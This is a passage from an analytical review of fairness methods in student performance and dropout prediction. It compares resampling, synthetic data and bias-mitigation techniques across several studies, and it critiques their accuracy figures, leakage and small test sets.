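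Other work suggests that gaps between groups often remain after group sizes are balanced. Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Fairness of Course Success Prediction Models*, compared models trained on equal and unequal demographic groups. Summarizing the paper, the education writer Stephen Downes reports that no model was consistently fair in all three courses, and that blaming unfairness on group sizes can let it persist after the sizes are equal. Sha and colleagues describe a similar finding by Deho and colleagues, whose dropout prediction models still reproduced biases in the data after they equalized the numbers of native and non-native English speakers.

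### Why the conclusions differ

The experiments vary on almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| Experiment | Size of test | What the researchers made equal | Balanced before or after the split | Main measure of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues, OULAD | About 4,960 records | Men and women | After | ABROCA |
| Cheng and colleagues, race | 54 students, or about 95 records after copying | Two racial groups | Apparently before | Four gaps at one threshold |
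| Cock and colleagues, game | 264 pupils over ten rounds | Combinations of gender, school and outcome | After | Recall gap |
| Endahti and colleagues | 726 students | Outcomes | After | Parity, recall and odds gaps |

An experiment's size matters most in judging how far to believe its result. Sha and colleagues tested on roughly 90 times as many OULAD records as Cheng and colleagues had students, and their changes in AUC were correspondingly small and steady. The large gains in accuracy appear in the smallest experiment, which is also the one where copied records probably reached the test set.

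Both teams balanced groups and did not balance outcomes, but the Indiana data needed far more copying. Equalizing the genders in OULAD by copying would take about 1.2 records per woman, while equalizing the racial groups in Indiana took more than seven records per student in the smaller group. Sha and colleagues had excluded random copying, partly because it can make a model fit its training data too closely. The Indiana experiment therefore tested a method that the earlier experiment had ruled out, and did so under harder conditions.

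Because the studies use different measures, their conclusions could both be sound without conflicting. Suppose balancing helped a model rank the at-risk students in a small, high-risk group as well as those in the large one. ABROCA would fall, but the model would also find more of the small group's at-risk students, so it might flag more of that group and widen the parity gap. Sha and colleagues would count this change as a gain in fairness, while Cheng and colleagues would count it as a loss. A school using the model to offer tutoring would reach more of the students who needed help.

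## Experiments that change which students the model learns from

Most of the experiments so far compare one balanced training set with the original data. In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead kept the number of training records fixed and raised the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils from zero to 100%, ten points at a time. Errors changed a great deal but accuracy hardly changed, more because of base rates than race.

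### Changing the racial mix

The models predicted whether American pupils would finish ninth-grade maths in the top or bottom half. One dataset covered about 3,000 pupils at ten private middle schools, and the other covered more than 20,000 pupils at 940 high schools. The inputs included earlier results and surveys of pupils and parents, but not race.

Jeong and colleagues count a prediction as positive when the model expects a pupil to finish in the top half. Their "false positive" is therefore a pupil who finishes in the bottom half despite being predicted to finish in the top half, which they describe as giving the pupil the benefit of the doubt. If at-risk pupils are those who will finish in the bottom half, a false positive is a missed at-risk pupil and a "false negative" is a false alarm. In these terms, the results for a random forest trained on the high school data in its natural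 mix are as follows.

| | White and Asian | Black, Hispanic and Native American |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 43% | 62% |
| Flagged | 42% | 65% |
| Recall | 70% | 82% |
| False alarm rate | 21% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |

The predictions are equally accurate for Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils as for White and Asian pupils, but the mistakes differ. If a school used the predictions to assign pupils to basic and advanced maths classes, it would wrongly put 37% of the capable pupils in the first group in the basic class, compared with 21% in the second. If it used them to offer tutoring, it would reach a larger share of the struggling pupils in the first group than in the second.

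As the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils in the training data rose, the models flagged more pupils of every race. In the high school data, the share of at-risk pupils the models missed fell from about 40% to 10%, while the false alarm rate rose from about 20% to 50%. In the middle school data, misses fell from 45% to 25% and false alarms rose from 20% to 40%. Both groups' errors moved in the same direction, although the abstract describes a trade-off "between student groups", which might suggest that one group gained what the other lost. Accuracy within each group varied by no more than five points and was slightly higher when more of the training data came from that group.

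The cause is the base rate, the share of pupils in the training set who are at risk. It is 43% when the set contains only White and Asian high school pupils and 62% when it contains only Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils. If at-risk pupils' records looked alike in both groups, switching from the first set to the second would multiply every pupil's predicted odds of being at risk by about 2.2. A threshold of 50% in the second model would then flag the same pupils as a threshold of 32% in the first.

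Jeong and colleagues' ROC curves support this explanation. The curves for the 11 mixtures almost coincide, and each model falls at a different point along them, so changing the racial mix had roughly the same effect as moving the threshold. But the curves pool all pupils, so they could hide small changes in how well the models ranked pupils within each group.

The mix mattered largely because the model could not easily tell the groups apart. When Jeong and colleagues trained a model to predict students' race from the other inputs, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 66% for guessing that everyone was White or Asian.

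Different base rates explain only part of the gap. In another test, the researchers removed low-performing Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils until the base rates matched. Judging from the published error rates, 43% of each group was at risk in the test data too, yet the false alarm rate was still 27% for Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils and 15% for the others. The model was still using inputs that differ between the groups, such as family income and parents' education. With the base rates left unmatched, dropping the five inputs that revealed most about race cut the false alarm gap from 16 points to 11 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropping everything about parents and family background cut the gap to 9 points but lowered accuracy by about four points.

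Jeong and colleagues conclude that the fairest training set, judged by the gaps in both kinds of error, contains only White and Asian pupils. That set also produces the fewest false alarms, so it makes some sense for a school deciding who may take advanced maths. It would be a poor choice for a school offering tutoring, because it misses more struggling pupils of every race than the other training sets do. Either school could get much the same result by training on everyone and choosing its threshold openly.

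### Equal accuracy or better accuracy for underserved students

A university might want its model to be equally accurate for every race, or to work best for students the university has served badly in the past. Jiang and Pardos (2021), in *Towards Equity and Algorithmic Fairness in Student Grade Prediction*, call the first aim fairness and the second equity, and tested training weights designed for each.

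Their data covered 82,309 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, and 1.97 million course enrolments between 2012 and 2019. A neural network predicted each student's next grades from earlier ones. The researchers trained it on semesters up to summer 2018 and tested it on autumn 2019, much as a university would use it. They treated an A as the positive outcome, and 56% of enrolments resulted in one. "At risk" here therefore means only that a student will get less than an A, a far milder outcome than failing.

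The researchers first gave rarer grades more weight. Averaged over all the model versions they tried, recall rose from 73.1% to 74.9% and the false alarm rate from 19.9% to 21.6%. Class balancing usually raises both rates, though the increases here were small. Accuracy rose for the four underrepresented groups and fell slightly for White, Asian and international students, so the researchers kept these weights in later comparisons.

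Jiang and Pardos then added weights by race. One scheme gave every race the same total weight. Another gave each race a weight of one minus its six-year graduation rate. With graduation rates of 95% and 80%, for example, the weights would be 0.05 and 0.20, so the second group's records would count four times as much. They preferred subtraction because dividing one by the graduation rate would make those records count only about 1.2 times as much.

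They compared these schemes with adding race to the inputs and with adversarial learning. Adversarial learning trains a second predictor to guess students' race from the network's internal representation of their records, and penalizes the network when the guess is correct.

| | White | Chicano/ Latino | African American | Native American | Pacific Islander | Range of accuracy across races | Range of recall across races |
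|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights by race | 76.5% | 76.1% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 2.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Equal weight for each race | 74.5% | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 80.4% | 6.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Weights from graduation rates | 76.3% | 76.0% | 76.6% | 78.3% | 76.4% | 2.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Race as an input | 77.0% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 79.7% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 13.5 points |
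| Adversarial learning | 76.8% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 77.3% | 76.4% | 1.5 points | 8.8 points |

(The first five columns show accuracy. The ranges also take in Asian and international students.)

Weighting the races equally widened the differences in accuracy between them. It lowered accuracy for every group except Pacific Islanders, who make up about 0.2% of students but were given as much weight as the largest group. The paper lists an overall accuracy of 76.9% for this model, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies below 76% in every group but the smallest. Adversarial learning came closest to equal treatment, though compared with the unweighted model it narrowed the range of accuracy by only half a point and the range of recall by a point and a half.

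In Jiang and Pardos's table, the graduation-rate weights improved accuracy for two of the four historically underserved groups, African American and Native American students, and slightly reduced it for Chicano/Latino students and Pacific Islanders. Jiang and Pardos nevertheless write that the weights improved accuracy for most of these groups.

Although the dataset has nearly two million enrolments, it provides very little evidence about the smallest groups, where the gains amount to a few more correct predictions. The percentages for Native American students are consistent with a test set of 300 enrolments, in which the graduation-rate weights raised the number of correct predictions from 234 to 235. The percentages for Pacific Islanders are consistent with 148 enrolments, in which equal weighting raised the number from 114 to 119, an improvement singled out in the paper as noticeable.

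The more robust finding is that training a separate model for each race lowered accuracy for every group. Evidently, the records of students of one race contain patterns that help the model predict outcomes for students of other races. A university that discarded most of the larger groups' records to make the groups equal in size would lose some of that information.

### Balancing by behaviour

Weighting by race assumes that students of the same race have something in common that the model has failed to learn. Cock and colleagues argue that the important difference between students is how they study, and that gender or country is only a rough proxy for it. They therefore oversampled by behaviour, copying records without using any protected trait.

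The five profiles for the linear algebra course came from earlier research and were based on students' time management, effort and awareness of their own learning. The smallest profile, with 15% of the class, contained students who struggled with all three. The six profiles for the tug-of-war game were based on how pupils explored the rules. The table shows the gaps in recall, in percentage points, with and without oversampling. The second gap is between schools for the game, and between students with high school diplomas from different countries for the algebra course.

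| | Gender gap | School or country gap |
|---|---|---|
| Game, original data | 17 | 16 |
| Game, balanced by gender, school and outcome | 8 | 5 |
| Game, balanced by behaviour | 9 | 10 |
| Algebra, original data | 13 | 16 |
| Algebra, balanced by gender | 7 | 26 |
| Algebra, balanced by gender and country | 2 | 2 |
| Algebra, balanced by behaviour | 1 | 9 |

Behavioural oversampling narrowed all four gaps, although balancing combinations of traits narrowed three of them more. Balancing by gender alone roughly halved the gender gap in the algebra course but widened the gap between countries by ten points. A developer who checked only the gender gap would have missed this.

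Part of the improvement may again come from flagging more students. The smallest behavioural profiles in the algebra course included the students who struggled most, so copying their records probably raised the failure rate in the training data, and therefore the model's scores. Cock and colleagues also report that behavioural oversampling in this course increased the difference between men and women in false alarms, although the difference in recall almost vanished.

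The method also relied partly on protected traits, because the researchers used gender and school or country to pick the best of their five versions. A college without those data could not choose a version this way or, as Cock and colleagues acknowledge, check whether the gaps had narrowed.

### Inventing students with generative models

Some researchers generate new rows with models that learn the patterns of a whole table, rather than copying records or interpolating between them. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network generates student records and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training them against each other improves both. Such a model can learn how attendance, marks and background vary together. But its only information about a rare group comes from the few real records in its training data, and it may fill the gaps with patterns from the majority.

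*Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (Liu, Deho and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test on student records that measures fairness as well as accuracy. It used three datasets, comparing 395 Portuguese secondary pupils by sex, 5,550 OULAD students by disability and 21,792 American law students by race. The researchers made artificial versions of each dataset with five generators, trained four types of model on the artificial records and tested them on real students.

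CTGAN is a general-purpose GAN for tables, while ADSGAN and PATEGAN are designed to protect privacy. DECAF is designed for fairness and removes chosen causal links between a protected trait and the outcome. DistilGPT2 is a small language model from 2019, so its results are weak evidence of what current language models could generate. The fairness score is one minus the average of three gaps between groups: ABROCA, the difference in error rate, and the difference in true positive rate.

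| Training data | Portuguese pupils, fairness | AUC | OULAD, fairness | AUC | Law students, fairness | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| CTGAN | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| ADSGAN | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| PATEGAN | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
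| DECAF | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that DECAF best balances fairness and privacy, but acknowledge that it predicts less accurately. On OULAD, its predictions were no better than chance, so they treated disabled and other students alike. The law data provide a more meaningful comparison because the model could still rank students to some extent. On those data, the average gap fell from 13 points to 9, and AUC fell by 0.13.

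The generators that kept most of the accuracy did not make predictions fairer in the two larger datasets. CTGAN matched the real records' AUC on OULAD and came close on the law data, but its fairness score was lower on both. Liu and colleagues replaced the real training data with these artificial tables. They did not test adding artificial students only where a group had too few students, which most developers would want to do.

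They also applied four fairness methods to the artificial data and report that these helped more there than on real data. For instance, reweighing improved fairness on the law data by 21.5% for CTGAN and 5.7% for real records. But CTGAN started from a much lower score. Applying those percentages to the original scores gives about 0.91 for CTGAN and 0.92 for real records, so reweighing only brought the artificial data to about the same level as the real data. On OULAD, the same calculation gives CTGAN a slight advantage, with about 0.98 against 0.96 for real records.

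Liu and colleagues generated each artificial dataset only once, so another run might rank the generators differently. They also seem to have trained the generators on all the real records before setting aside real students for testing. If so, this leakage would make the generators look better than they are.

A generator must also make up outcomes, and these can be consistently too high or too low. In the *Cyborg Data* (2025) experiment, a language model supplied some of the essay scores used to train smaller models. Scores for every demographic group fell as the language model supplied more of the training data. Comparing groups might not reveal such a problem, because all the groups' scores fall together.

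Newer work focuses more directly on rare groups. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) mathematically analyzes adding artificial inputs when groups differ in size or in their mix of outcomes. ikhado's *FaireduPlus* code generates student records with either CTGAN or a language model and is meant to make predictions fairer for intersections of protected groups. It supports OULAD and reads test students from a separate file, which makes leakage easier to avoid.

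### High accuracy with no check by group

Other studies of artificial student data report excellent accuracy but not which students benefit. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Predicting Student Performance Using SMOTE and GAN Techniques* (Alnassar, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether 7,521 learners would pass computing courses on Coursera, an online platform. Its best model reached an AUC of 0.97, but the paper gives no results by gender, race or any other protected trait.

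Their results also show how balancing can work against the students it is supposed to help. Only 2,432 of the learners passed, so passing was the rarer outcome and SMOTE generated synthetic records of successful learners. The table shows how this affected a random forest.

| | Failing learners flagged | Passing learners flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 88% | 39% | 0.84 |
| SMOTE | 73% | 14% | 0.84 |
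| SMOTE, then deletion of atypical records | 85% | 8% | 0.96 |

Ordinary SMOTE left the ranking unchanged and lowered the scores, so the model missed more than twice as many failing learners. AUC rose sharply only with the version that also appears to delete records whose neighbours have the opposite outcome. The deletions removed nearly 30% of the failing learners, presumably the hardest to predict, leaving 3,629 of 5,089. Alnassar and colleagues state that they resampled before splitting the data for cross-validation, and they expect this to have inflated the results only slightly. But it meant that the deleted learners were missing from the test data as well.

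The best model, with the AUC of 0.97, learned from GAN-generated records that had gone through the same process, and the researchers apparently used such records to cross-validate it too. Its headline error rate of 3% is the share of passing learners it wrongly flagged. It correctly flagged 85% of failing learners, slightly fewer than the random forest trained on the original data. When the researchers simply added the GAN's records to the real ones, the best AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.85 without them.

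Chinodakufa, Shafin and Ahmed (2026), in *Synthetic Data in Education*, resampled 10,000 student records by race but reported only how realistic, useful and private the artificial data were overall, not for each group. The dataset has five racial or ethnic categories, the largest with 32% of students and the smallest with 7%. Models trained on copied or SMOTE-generated records scored 0.997 when tested on real data, while those trained on the output of three neural generators scored between 0.53 and 0.83.

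The near-perfect scores may overstate the models' accuracy. The copied records were identical to real ones, SMOTE's were nearly identical, and the researchers describe applying SMOTE to the whole original dataset. If they didn't set aside the test students first, the training data would have included copies or near-copies of some of them. Chinodakufa and colleagues point out that the similarity is also a privacy problem, because sharing a copied record means sharing a real student's data. They recommend copying and SMOTE for internal use only.

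Their review of earlier work includes a result that shows why overall scores cannot replace a check by group. Jiang, Belitz and Bosch generated student datasets designed to produce unfair predictions, to test fairness methods. They increased unfairness by an average of 156% while models trained on the data predicted as well as before.

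## How much accuracy is lost when group gaps are reduced

While Jiang, Belitz and Bosch deliberately made student data unfair, other researchers have applied methods meant to narrow the gaps between groups and compared accuracy before and after. One of the largest of these experiments, *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Opoku, Pei and Xing, 2025), used the records of 25,690 OULAD students. Most of the methods it tested left accuracy about the same, but one reduced it markedly and often widened the gaps. In the other studies, the believable losses in accuracy are mostly between zero and three percentage points. But several published results can't be right, and some of those that look sound come from test sets of about 80 pupils.

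### Changing the inputs

The simplest fairness method drops the protected trait from the model's inputs. This often changes little, as Cheng and colleagues found with race. *Evaluating Fairness Strategies in Educational Data Mining* (Raftopoulos, Davrazos and Kotsiantis, 2025) describes a study in which Deho and colleagues used three years of dropout data from an Australian university. Including or leaving out gender, age, disability and home language made only a marginal difference to fairness and accuracy. Jeong and colleagues had more success by dropping the inputs that revealed most about race, such as family income.

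The disparate impact remover keeps such inputs but changes their values so that they have the same distribution in every group. Suppose the median student attends 80% of classes in group A and 60% in group B. A full repair gives both students 70%, and matches every other percentile in the same way. Students keep their rank within their own group, but attendance no longer reveals which group they belong to. A partial repair moves each value only part of the way. At 0.8, the setting Raftopoulos and colleagues used, the two medians would become 72% and 68%.

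How much accuracy is lost depends on why the groups differed. The repair removes information that helps predict failure if B's students fail more often partly because they attend less, but it removes an error if B's attendance looks lower only because its teachers record it more strictly.

### Changing the training

Other methods add a penalty to the quantity that a model minimizes in training:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × unfairness

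The unfairness term might be the difference between the groups' average scores. A larger λ puts more weight on equality and less on accuracy. The prejudice remover is a version of this method for logistic regression.

In adversarial training, which Jiang and Pardos used on Berkeley grades, the penalty comes from a second model that tries to guess each student's group:

total loss = prediction loss − λ × second model's loss

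The first model's total can fall when its output reveals less about group membership, which pushes the model towards flagging more equal shares of each group even when their base rates differ.

### Changing the scores or the flags

Post-processing changes a trained model's output without changing the model itself. The simplest version gives each group its own threshold. Another version, the reject option, changes predictions only for students whose scores are close to the threshold, where the model is least sure. Among these students, it gives the good outcome to members of the disadvantaged group and the bad outcome to the rest.

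Equalized-odds post-processing is designed to give groups the same recall and the same false alarm rate, if necessary by changing some flags at random. In the tutoring example, only the false alarm rates differ, at 6.7% in A and 25.7% in B. One way to match them is to remove 14% of A's flags at random and flag a random 21% of A's unflagged students. A's recall stays at 60%, but its needless flags rise from 60 to 231, and accuracy over both groups falls from 80% to 71%.

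Calibrated equalized odds is also meant to keep the scores calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof rules out matching both kinds of error in that case, so the method matches only one kind, or a weighted mixture of the two. In the group with the smaller error, it replaces some students' scores, chosen at random, with the group's base rate.

Matching the groups' average scores for at-risk students can make predictions much worse for one group. In the example, calibrated scores for these students average 32% in A and 38% in B. To bring B's average down to A's, the method must give about three quarters of B's students a score of 30%, regardless of their records. At a threshold of 50%, B's recall then falls from 60% to about 15% while A's stays at 60%, which creates a gap of about 45 points.

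### The Open University experiment

Opoku and colleagues counted students who failed or withdrew as at risk, which made up 43% of the students. Logistic regression classified 75% of students correctly, and boosted trees 74%. Flagging nobody would have been correct for 57%. They compared students by gender, age, disability and neighbourhood deprivation, and applied four methods for reducing group gaps to logistic regression: reweighing, dropping the trait being compared, the disparate impact remover and calibrated equalized odds.

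For gender, balanced accuracy stayed near 0.78 with every method, and the equal opportunity gap was small. Most methods also did well on the other traits, but calibrated equalized odds had lower accuracy and larger gaps for age and deprivation, and the largest gap of any method for disability. Opoku and colleagues plot these losses without stating their size.

The calculation for groups A and B suggests why one method could make both accuracy and fairness worse. Opoku and colleagues' result is evidence about one rather unusual method, though they see it as support for a broader criticism of post-processing. They didn't test separate thresholds, which Cruz and Hardt had found to be as good as any other fairness method.

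The balanced accuracy of 0.78 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Before any adjustment, logistic regression correctly classified 70% of the students who failed or withdrew and 79% of those who passed, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.745. Its AUC was 0.83, so no threshold could raise its balanced accuracy much above 0.75 if the scores of both kinds of student follow bell curves of the same width. The 0.78 may therefore come from a different model or a different measure. The discrepancy is 3.5 points, more than most of the accuracy losses in other studies. The comparison between methods may still hold, but only if the cause of the discrepancy affected them all equally.

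It is also unclear whether the equal opportunity gap compares at-risk students or passing students. Opoku and colleagues want at-risk students to be equally likely to be identified in every group, but their definition of balanced accuracy treats passing as the positive outcome. If their equal opportunity gap does too, closing it would equalize how often passing students are wrongly flagged as at risk. The model could still miss a larger share of at-risk students with disabilities than of those without.

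The inputs include the number of assessments each student completed and the student's total clicks, apparently over the whole course. Students who withdraw early hand in few assignments, so these totals partly record the outcome, which is a form of leakage. The totals also make background information nearly redundant, so dropping or altering it lowers accuracy only slightly. The same methods could lower accuracy more at the start of a course, before these totals are available.

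The paper is inconsistent about dropping the trait, listing it among the effective methods in one place and among those that "may introduce significant trade-offs" in another.

### Perfect accuracy

Raftopoulos and colleagues tested seven methods on three datasets, the largest of which had 22,437 students from OULAD. They excluded students who withdrew, which left 31% of the sample at risk. Logistic regression alone had an accuracy of 79% and a demographic parity gap of 9 points between men and women. Reweighing hardly changed either figure. The prejudice remover had an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 8 points, and adversarial training had an accuracy of 83% and a gap of 7 points.

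Accuracy may have improved along with fairness only because the neural network used in adversarial training predicts better than logistic regression. Measuring the adversary's effect on accuracy would have required training the same network without it.

The much higher accuracies reported for two other methods are not believable. Learned fair representations, which re-encodes student records to hide group membership, reached 99.8%, and calibrated equalized odds reached 100% with all three types of model. Calibrated equalized odds is a post-processing method that works from a student's score and group, so it cannot correct every mistake of a model that is wrong about a fifth of students unless it had access to the true outcomes.

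The gaps also contradict the accuracy figures. After calibrated equalized odds, the three perfect models had demographic parity gaps of 9 to 38 points for disability. Perfect models make identical predictions, so they would all have the same gap on the same students. The learned fair representations method can replace the recorded outcomes with its own. A model scored against those would look almost perfect, which may be what happened here. Raftopoulos and colleagues still recommend this method as the best balance between fairness and accuracy.

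They also misread the direction of some gaps. Among 923 people taking an online course, the original models had a demographic parity gap of 3 to 4 points. Adversarial training produced a gap of 7 points in the opposite direction, which they describe as a more pronounced reduction. Among 478 school pupils, they count an increase in the gap to 27 points as the best result for fairness. Their most plausible estimate of lost accuracy comes from the online course, where applying equalized odds lowered the three models' accuracy by about three points, from 91–95% to 88–92%.

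### Small losses in small test sets

Two further studies use records from the same two Portuguese secondary schools. *Beyond Performance* (2025) predicted which of 395 pupils would pass, of whom 124 had failed. The researchers set aside 79 pupils for testing and applied SMOTE to the rest. Adversarial training, with sex and school as the protected traits, then lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 1.8 points and reduced the demographic parity gap from 4.8 points to 2.1. The paper adds the differences in recall and false alarm rate, so its figures must be halved to give the average odds gap, which fell from 14.9 points to 9.0.

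With 79 test pupils, each pupil counts for 1.3 points of accuracy and, if the sexes are about equal in number, for about 2.5 points of the demographic parity gap between them. The accuracy loss is therefore equivalent to one or two pupils, and the parity improvement to about one. The researchers found similar improvements with five random seeds. This shows that the training is stable, but if every run was tested on the same 79 pupils, it is little evidence that the improvements would hold for others.

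Logistic regression was unlikely to lose much accuracy in this task because it used two earlier grades from the same course. Its accuracy before the adjustment was 96%. All the models did substantially worse without those grades. A school that wanted predictions before the first grades were available would have to rely more on family background, and hiding sex or school might then have a different effect on accuracy.

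SMOTE probably came before both measurements, so the 1.8 points reflect adversarial training on balanced data. The study doesn't show what SMOTE alone did to the gaps, but it did change the scores. For boosted trees, the best threshold after SMOTE was a 25% chance of passing, well below the usual 50%. The odds calculation predicts a shift in this direction. With 31% of pupils failing, a pupil with an even chance of passing should get a score of about 31% after balancing.

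The study also found a demographic parity gap of 35 points between groups defined by both sex and mother's education, although the gaps for most single traits were fairly small. The estimate is rough because each combined group has very few pupils. Still, a method that narrows the gap between boys and girls may leave a larger gap between smaller groups unchanged.

In *Enhancing Fairness and Explainability in Student Performance Prediction Using Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Hou and Chen (2026) combined resampling, which made rare grades count for more, with adversarial training and a fairness penalty. Accuracy fell from 86% to 85%, while the demographic parity gap fell from 12 points to 2 for gender and from 15 to 5 for socioeconomic status. They tested on a fifth of the data, which was 79 pupils for mathematics and about 130 for Portuguese, so one point of accuracy is about one pupil in either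 subject.

Hou and Chen then removed parts of the system one at a time. Without adversarial training, the gender gap was 8 points. Without the penalty, accuracy returned to 86% and the gender gap to 12 points, the same as in the original model. This suggests that adversarial training and resampling did not reduce the gender gap without the penalty. But they never removed the resampling, and they don't make clear whether the original model also used it, so its contribution to the final result is unknown.

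Along with the one-point loss in accuracy, the kind of error changed. Hou and Chen treat doing well as the positive outcome. Recall rose from 83% to 85%, and precision fell from 84% to 83%. If these figures are for that outcome alone, the number of struggling pupils whom the model wrongly expected to do well rose by roughly a tenth. A school offering tutoring would care more about that increase than about the one-point loss in accuracy.

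### A model worse than guessing

*A Comparison of Bias Mitigation Techniques for Educational Classification Tasks* (Wongvorachan, Bulut and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest loss of accuracy. Its models predicted dropout among 16,136 American high school students, 2,004 of whom had dropped out. Before splitting the data into halves for training and testing, the researchers used SMOTE-NC to increase the number of dropouts to 11,305 and removed other students until the two outcomes were equally common, so more than four fifths of the "dropouts" in the test half were synthetic. A decision tree correctly classified 84% of the records.

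Balancing the data had already left men and women with almost the same dropout rate, so the weights for reweighing by sex and outcome were all between 0.994 and 1.007, and reweighing changed nothing. The researchers then used the same weights to decide how many records of each kind to copy or remove, and accuracy fell to 46%. They present this loss of accuracy as a consequence of reducing bias.

Random guessing would have been right about half the time, and changing the size of each group by less than 1% shouldn't make a model less accurate than that. More likely, something went wrong when the researchers retrained the tree. For instance, outcomes may have been matched to the wrong students' records. The retrained models treated men and women much more alike, but random guessing would also treat them alike.

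The reject option, which Wongvorachan and colleagues recommend, reduced accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.2%, but it hardly changed the gap. The ratio of women's false alarm rate to men's was 0.53 before the adjustment and 0.55 after it. The researchers call the original model biased and the adjusted one unbiased because they set the limit at 0.53, after searching for a value at which the original model would fail. Both models would fail the more common four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The researchers also misread the ratio, stating that the original model was more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

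### How far the methods alter student records

If a fairness method changes the data a great deal, staff may find it hard to explain a prediction to a student, and accuracy doesn't measure this problem. *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation* (Lin and Stinar, 2026) quantifies these changes with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For example, moving a tenth of students from 40% attendance to 60% gives a distance of 2 percentage points.

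One study applied reweighing, SMOTE, the disparate impact remover and Fair-SMOTE to four datasets of between 145 and 714 students, then trained random forests on the adjusted data. Fair-SMOTE generates artificial records to balance both outcomes and groups. On average, reweighing changed the data distributions most and the disparate impact remover least. How much a method changed the distributions had no clear relationship with how much it reduced gender gaps.

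The distance only roughly indicates what a tutor would notice. Reweighing changes how much each student counts but leaves every record unchanged. The disparate impact remover changes the records, so a student with 80% attendance on the register might have 72% in the model's data. Lin and Stinar suggest reweighing where staff need to review the original values, even though its average distance is larger.

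Lin and Stinar's results are discouraging for SMOTE as a fairness method. The demographic parity gap between men and women stayed at 5 points in one dataset and grew in the other three, from 9 points to 14, from 3 to 23, and, in the Portuguese mathematics data, from 27 to 32. Lin and Stinar state that all four methods reduced bias in the mathematics data, but SMOTE did so only as measured by the ratio between the shares of men and women predicted to pass.

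Reweighing looks much better. It reduced the gap from 27 points to 4 in mathematics and from 9 to 1 in Portuguese, while AUC rose by 0.03 in mathematics and did not change in Portuguese. But 57% of the men and 50% of the women actually passed mathematics, which implies weights between 0.93 and 1.09, and such small adjustments seem unlikely to narrow the gap by 23 points. The original model's gap was nearly four times the true difference of 7 points, so that model may have been unusually bad, and almost any retraining might have narrowed the gap.

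Other results are just as erratic. The disparate impact remover raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.89 for physics students, which is surprising for a method that removes information. In mathematics, it lowered AUC from 0.58 to 0.44, worse than chance. In the smallest dataset, 15 of the 58 women passed, so each of the five test rounds would have included about three women who passed.

### The measured costs side by side

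The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, unless another measure is listed. "Parity" is the demographic parity gap. AUC changes are in hundredths, so a fall from 0.77 to 0.60 appears as −17.

| Study and data | Class balancing | Fairness method | Change in accuracy | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opoku and colleagues, OULAD | None | Dropping the trait, reweighing or disparate impact remover | Little or none (balanced accuracy) | Mostly smaller (equal opportunity) |
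| Opoku and colleagues, OULAD | None | Calibrated equalized odds | Marked loss, except for gender | Larger for age and deprivation |
| Raftopoulos and colleagues, OULAD, gender | None | Prejudice remover | +1 | Parity 9 to 8 points |
| Raftopoulos and colleagues, OULAD, gender | None | Adversarial training | +4, with a different type of model | Parity 9 to 7 points |
| Raftopoulos and colleagues, online course | None | Equalized odds | About −3 | Slightly smaller |
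| *Beyond Performance*, Portuguese pupils | SMOTE, probably before and after | Adversarial training | −1.8 | Parity 4.8 to 2.1 points |
| Hou and Chen, Portuguese pupils, gender | Resampling, effect not separable | Penalty and adversarial training | −1 | Parity 12 to 2 points |
| Wongvorachan and colleagues, US dropout, sex | SMOTE-NC and undersampling, before and after | Reject option | −0.1 | False alarm ratio 0.53 to 0.55 |
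| Wongvorachan and colleagues, US dropout, sex | SMOTE-NC and undersampling, before and after | Resampling by sex and outcome | −38, probably an error | False alarm ratio 0.53 to 1.06 |
| Lin and Stinar, four datasets, gender | None | Reweighing | AUC −17 to +7 | Parity −23 to +1 points |
| Lin and Stinar, four datasets, gender | None | Disparate impact remover | AUC −14 to +26 | Parity −25 to +2 points |
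| Lin and Stinar, four datasets, gender | SMOTE is the method tested | SMOTE | AUC −26 to +5 | Parity 0 to +20 points |

Without the near-perfect scores and the model that did worse than guessing, the reported changes in accuracy range from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of four. The gain probably comes from the switch to a neural network, so the best estimate these studies support is a loss of zero to three points. This estimate is rough because the reject option did almost nothing, and so barely lowered accuracy, while the losses in the two studies of Portuguese pupils amount to only one or two fewer correct predictions.

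Calibrated equalized odds appears to reduce accuracy the most, though Opoku and colleagues give no figure for it. Among the methods with believable figures, ordinary equalized odds loses the most accuracy. The disparate impact remover is the least predictable method. In Raftopoulos and colleagues' comparison of disabled and other OULAD students, it left a naive Bayes model with 62% accuracy, below the 69% from flagging nobody. Reweighing lost little accuracy in both OULAD experiments, but it also had little effect.

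The accuracy loss is hardest to interpret in Hou and Chen's study, because balancing may have differed between the two models they compared. In the other studies that balanced outcomes first, the loss from the fairness method is at least separate from the effect of balancing. But those studies don't show what would happen if a college applied the same method to its original data, with a threshold suited to the original scores.

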